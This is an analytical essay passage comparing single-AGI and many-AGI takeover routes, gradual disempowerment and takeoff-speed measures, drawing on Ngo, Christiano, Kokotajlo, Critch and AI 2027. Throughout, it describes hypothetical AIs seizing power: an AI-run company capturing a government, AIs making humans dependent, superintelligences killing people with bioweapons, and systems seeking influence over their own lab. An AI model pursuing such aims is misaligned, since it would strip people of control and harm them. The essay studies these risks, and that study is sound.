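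A more hopeful argument is that rival AGIs would fight each other instead of humans. This could protect people if some AGIs were aligned or needed human help to win, but the fighting would not by itself put humans back in charge. China's warlords fought one another repeatedly, and whichever faction was strongest took control of the government in Beijing. A war between AGIs could also be the shock that Christiano thinks would start a correlated automation failure. Shulman imagined a mixed outcome in which AIs take over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's AIs remain under human control and both kinds of state survive.

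### Losing influence without power-seeking AIs

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control even if no AI set out to take it. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need people. A state that relies on its citizens for taxes and military service has a reason to keep them reasonably content. As AI replaces people in these roles, that reason weakens, and voting and consumer choice may also lose their effect. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to an existential catastrophe even if AI capabilities improve only incrementally.

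Their argument extends Ngo's point about corporations to society as a whole. It also implies that alignment is a less complete solution, because even perfectly obedient AIs could replace human workers and soldiers. But if AIs didn't resist correction, people would have more opportunity to reverse course. The argument therefore depends heavily on competition, which might stop a country or company from restoring human influence if that meant falling behind its rivals.

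*Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, points out that Kulveit and colleagues, like others who write about gradual disempowerment, assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power. This assumption needs defending, because a society in which most people were losing income and political influence might become unstable or turn against AI, and either could slow AI progress. An interruption would help in the long run only if people used it to recover their influence.

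Ngo argued in a March 2026 essay that changes which make an economy more efficient often leave people less able to survive and pursue their plans when others turn against them. He wrote that political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. His examples mostly concern human politics, such as American military supply chains that depend on Chinese production, but the same reasoning applies to the many-AGI route. Each decision to hand work to AGIs might be efficient, but together these decisions could leave humans helpless if the AGIs stopped cooperating. Ngo noted that Christiano, Hanson and Shulman often use economic ideas to forecast the future of AGI, and he credited economic thinkers with predicting how AI would spread through society. He suggested that economic factors may matter more while institutions are roughly stable, and that political factors may matter more once AIs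 can wield political power.

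## How takeoff speed bears on the two routes

A fast takeoff tends to lead to a single winner, because nobody else has time to catch up, and a slow one to many AGIs sharing power, because people have time to deploy them throughout the economy. But people measure takeoff speed in several ways, and some scenarios combine a slow takeoff with a single winner or a fast one with many AGIs.

### What people mean by a fast takeoff

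Ngo defines takeoff as the period from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. In 2018, Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by growth in the world economy. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes first. Even a slow takeoff requires growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than today's. Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance. AI Impacts compares Christiano's definition with Bostrom's, in which a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

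Ngo's and Christiano's measures can give different results. Suppose AI systems weaker than humans double world output over four years, and the first AGI then becomes superintelligent within a month. Ngo's takeoff period would be very short, but Christiano would call the takeoff slow. Christiano thought the real disagreement was about what happens before anyone builds a powerful AGI. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world already. He thought people who expected a fast takeoff were imagining a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This difference matters for the two routes because AGIs can't gain power inside the economy if nobody has deployed them there.

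Economic output is also an imperfect guide to AI progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually yet have little effect on the economy until just before it became transformative. Suppose AI accounts for 2% of world output and grows tenfold every year while everything else stays the same. Output rises by 18% in the first year and more than doubles in the second, without first having doubled over a four-year period. Kokotajlo has argued that people could lose the ability to prevent a takeover before economic growth accelerates at all.

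Ngo's measure has a different problem. Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, objected that AI systems have uneven abilities, so it is unclear when they reach "human level". A system could be far better than any human at mathematics but fail at tasks that most office workers find easy. Tom Davidson tried to avoid this problem in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* by measuring the time from when AI could do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could do all of them. He gave about a 50% chance that this would take less than three years. When he counted only tasks in AI research and development, the chance fell to about 30%, because he expected AI to automate its own development earlier than the rest of the economy.

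The end of the period is hard to identify too. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Google DeepMind report, superintelligence could emerge even if no individual system became smarter than a human. If a thousand copies grew tenfold each year, there would be 100 million after five years. That many fast-thinking copies sharing what they know might together count as superintelligent. This kind of takeoff would depend mostly on how quickly people could build computers.

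### Evidence for a short takeoff, and against a sudden jump

Ngo's evidence for a short takeoff period comes from games and human evolution. After a long period of development, the game-playing systems AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five each improved quickly from top amateur level to what he calls superhuman performance. That term overstates AlphaStar's performance, since it beat almost all human players but was not clearly better than the best professionals. Games also provide unlimited practice and a clear winner, both of which most real work lacks. In human evolution, our ancestors took only a few million years to become much more intelligent than chimpanzees, partly by growing larger brains. Ngo expects adding hardware to be much easier for AGIs than growing larger brains was for humans.

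Neither example shows that AI capabilities will jump before AI has transformed the world, which is what Ngo means by a discontinuous takeoff. He gives three arguments against such a jump. Many researchers will be competing to build general abilities into their systems, so they are unlikely to miss an easy improvement that would suddenly make one system much more capable. The supply of computing power, which some people regard as the main driver of AI progress, grows fairly continuously. And technology has usually improved continuously, as chess programs did over several decades.

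Christiano similarly argued that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an impact, so it should arrive first and change the world first. He acknowledged nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception. He thought the comparison between humans and chimpanzees was the best argument against his view, but a weak one, because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will be trying to make each AI system useful.

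These arguments make a discontinuity less likely, but a short takeoff remains quite possible. Ngo notes that his three arguments are all consistent with continuous progress that accelerates as AI systems do more of the research. The argument from competition is also weaker if one developer has much more computing power than the others, because that developer could pull ahead without finding anything its rivals had missed.

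### Whether AI research accelerates itself

Ngo thinks that in the long run the most important question is how much more progress AI research makes when the researchers are more intelligent. He expects AGIs eventually to do the vast majority of this research themselves, a process he calls recursive improvement. He argues that recursive improvement will eventually speed up AI progress dramatically if increasing an AGI's intelligence by some amount δ increases the intelligence of the best successor it can develop by more than δ.

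Suppose the first gain is 10 points on some scale of intelligence, and each later gain is 1.2 times the one before. The gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and the total grows without limit. If each gain is instead 0.8 times the one before, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and the total never exceeds 50.

Ngo's test still doesn't measure how fast progress will be, because it leaves out how long each generation takes. Suppose the ratio is 1.2 but each generation takes 1.5 times as long as the last. Gains per unit of time then fall from 10 to 8 to 6.4, so progress slows even though the AGIs pass the test. Conversely, if the ratio is 0.8 but the first generation takes one year and each later one takes half as long as the last, nearly all of the 50 points arrive within two years. That would be a short takeoff if 50 points were enough to reach superintelligence. The ratio also depends on the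 scale. Moving from 100 to 110 to 120 gives two equal gains in points, but the second is smaller in percentage terms.

One objection to Ngo's argument was that ideas are getting harder to find. For instance, it has taken more and more researchers to keep computer chips improving at a steady rate. The test can allow for this, because it concerns the best successor that an AGI can develop. If the remaining ideas are harder to find, the successor will be less capable and the ratio will be lower. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that the ratio will stay above one.

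On the other side, Ngo quotes Yudkowsky, who argued that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He added that humans made all their discoveries without using them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to improve itself in equivalent ways. Ngo considers this a strong argument that progress will eventually become much faster, but he is much less confident about when. Such self-improvement might not make a big difference until AGIs are already superintelligent, so the takeoff period could still be long.

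### What AI developers reported in 2026

AI systems already do a good deal of AI research, but developers disagree about how much this has sped up progress. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. An internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

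The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed the following month, when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements might be true, since AI could be doing a lot of useful work while other parts of the process, such as running large experiments, still limit the overall pace. If writing code takes half of a project's time, a tool that writes it instantly can only halve the project's length.

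cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) describes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI progress had sped up noticeably since that summer, partly because AI was doing more of the work of developing its successors. He argued that frontier development should therefore slow down. Some critics suspected that large developers wanted rules that smaller competitors would struggle to follow. Others, including Naam (2026) in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, were sceptical of recursive self-improvement itself.

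People can misjudge their own productivity. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools were far weaker than the systems of late 2026, so the 19% figure isn't much evidence about AI research now, but people at AI companies could make the same mistake. DeepMind's index is better evidence because it tracks results, though it covers one company and doesn't measure how much each generation of AI contributed to the next. We therefore can't tell from the reports whether Ngo's ratio is above one, and they come from a period when humans were still directing much of the work.

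### A slow takeoff with one winner

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a single AI or AI project could gain the ability to take over the world even in a slow takeoff. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance of this happening at 30% or more. He reasoned that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the most powerful state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress became ten times faster, a three-year lead would give as much advantage as a 30-year lead had.

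If progress runs at ten times the earlier pace, a six-month lead equals five years of earlier progress, well short of the 30 years in Kokotajlo's comparison. At a hundred times the pace, it equals 50 years, which would be enough. (Kokotajlo's own range for a six-month lead, 15 to 150 years, was three times too high.) So his argument requires either a lead of several years or a takeoff near the fast end of Christiano's range.

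Kokotajlo also had to explain how a project could keep its lead without being more innovative than the rest of the world combined. He suggested it could keep its own discoveries secret while using everything that others published. Christiano replied that AI projects depend on hardware, energy and data from the wider economy, so a project that traded its innovations would overtake one that kept them to itself. A commenter thought a company could avoid this problem by selling AI services without revealing how they worked, much as Google sells access to its search engine.

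Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake in his argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A project with 100 secret ideas is a year ahead if its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, but only about five weeks ahead once they discover 1,000 a year. It would then need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead. He withdrew the argument, but still thought that a company doing around 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. Leaks and spying might also speed up less than research, which would help the leader.

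Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead in this way but thought it much less plausible for a company. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company that AIs had already taken over, which would then gain control of the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some skulduggery rather than war. If one AI were in charge, this would be a single-AGI outcome reached by the means Ngo associates with many AGIs.

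### Fast takeoffs with more than one AGI

Christiano's *What failure looks like* assumes that people have deployed AI fairly widely, which he says becomes less likely as takeoff gets faster. With a fast enough takeoff, his expectations start to resemble the familiar story of one powerful AI that takes its creators by surprise. But he thinks the basic problems would be much the same, only inside one AI laboratory. Its staff might train systems to produce results that looked good, and some of those systems might seek influence over the laboratory. Many AGIs could be involved, even if the problem were confined to one laboratory.

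Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, described a fast takeoff across the whole economy. In his "flash economy", a breakthrough spreads so quickly that several systems become superintelligent over several months and no developer can monopolise it. The systems divide up territory to avoid fighting and run entire industries. People enjoy a year of great abundance, but by the second year they depend on the systems and can no longer oppose them. This scenario depends on developers sharing or leaking the breakthrough almost immediately. If one of them kept it secret, an equally fast takeoff could produce a single winner.

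*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is harder to classify. AI systems take over AI research at a leading American company, and progress becomes extremely rapid. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the scenario as ending in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In one ending, the government and businesses give the resulting superintelligence a large role in running the country. It reaches an agreement with a weaker Chinese AI, and the AIs later kill almost everyone with biological weapons. The takeoff is fast, but people deploy the AI widely and give it much of its power before the sudden attack.

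Kokotajlo's team followed it with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what they think should happen instead. The United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check that each side complies, so superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment. In this scenario, governments partly choose how fast takeoff happens.

Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin compared seven takeover scenarios in 2021 using three variables: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one AI or many take over, and what misaligned goals the AIs have. Ngo's single-AGI route covers the scenarios in which one AI takes over, and his many-AGI route covers those in which many do. Each route includes scenarios with and without a sudden jump in capabilities.

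| | One AGI can win alone | No AGI can win alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden or extremely rapid progress | Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's scenarios | Critch's "flash economy"; *AI 2027*, where the leading AI makes a deal with its rival |
| Faster progress than today, without a sudden jump | Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario | Both parts of *What failure looks like* |

Christiano's fast takeoff inside one laboratory belongs in the top row but could go in either column. Clarke and Martin's third variable separates scenarios within the same cell, such as the two parts of Christiano's essay.

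In a later analysis written with Clarke's help, Martin noted that fast and slow scenarios also depend on different assumptions. In a fast scenario, an AI must be capable enough to seize power quickly, but people don't have to keep using it despite repeated warnings. In a slow scenario, AIs get much of their power from people, so they need less ability to take it by force. But people must keep deploying these systems for years, perhaps even after serious accidents, which requires strong competitive pressure or a poor understanding of the danger.

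### A survey from 2020

The year Ngo published his report, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers which scenarios they found most likely. They contacted the researchers in August 2020, received 75 responses and published the results in 2021. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. Three involved AI takeover: a single AI that quickly became able to dominate the world, and the two parts of *What failure looks like*. The other two were war and deliberate misuse.

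The median estimate for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, compared with 20% for "other". Respondents disagreed widely despite these similar medians, and every option had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. They also reported low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. About 69% had lowered their estimate for the single-AI scenario since entering the field, though some may have done so only because they came to think another catastrophe would happen first.

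The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It could not have shown whether respondents cared more about speed or about the number of AIs, because its single-AI scenario specified that the system gained power "quickly". Someone who expected one AI to win slowly had no obvious option except "other".

### A month or a decade

In reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, Ngo said that his argument depends little on whether takeoff lasts a month or a decade. This is a reasonable defence of his claim that misaligned superintelligent AGIs would end up in control, because that claim depends on the balance of capabilities between them and everyone else. If people deployed misaligned AGIs for ten years and never learned to align them, the balance could end up as bad as it would after a month-long takeoff.

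The reply does not extend to claims about which route AGIs would take, because those depend on takeoff speed. A takeoff lasting a month would leave little time to put AGIs in charge of companies and armies, so the many-AGI route would be much less likely unless people had already deployed weaker systems widely. A takeoff lasting a decade would give competitors more chances to copy a leader's technology, which would make the single-AGI route harder.

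Takeoff speed also affects what Ngo says about people's ability to respond, including his hope of handing safety research over to aligned AGIs. If people had a decade, they could test some of that research on successive generations of AI, but in a month they would have to trust most of it untested.
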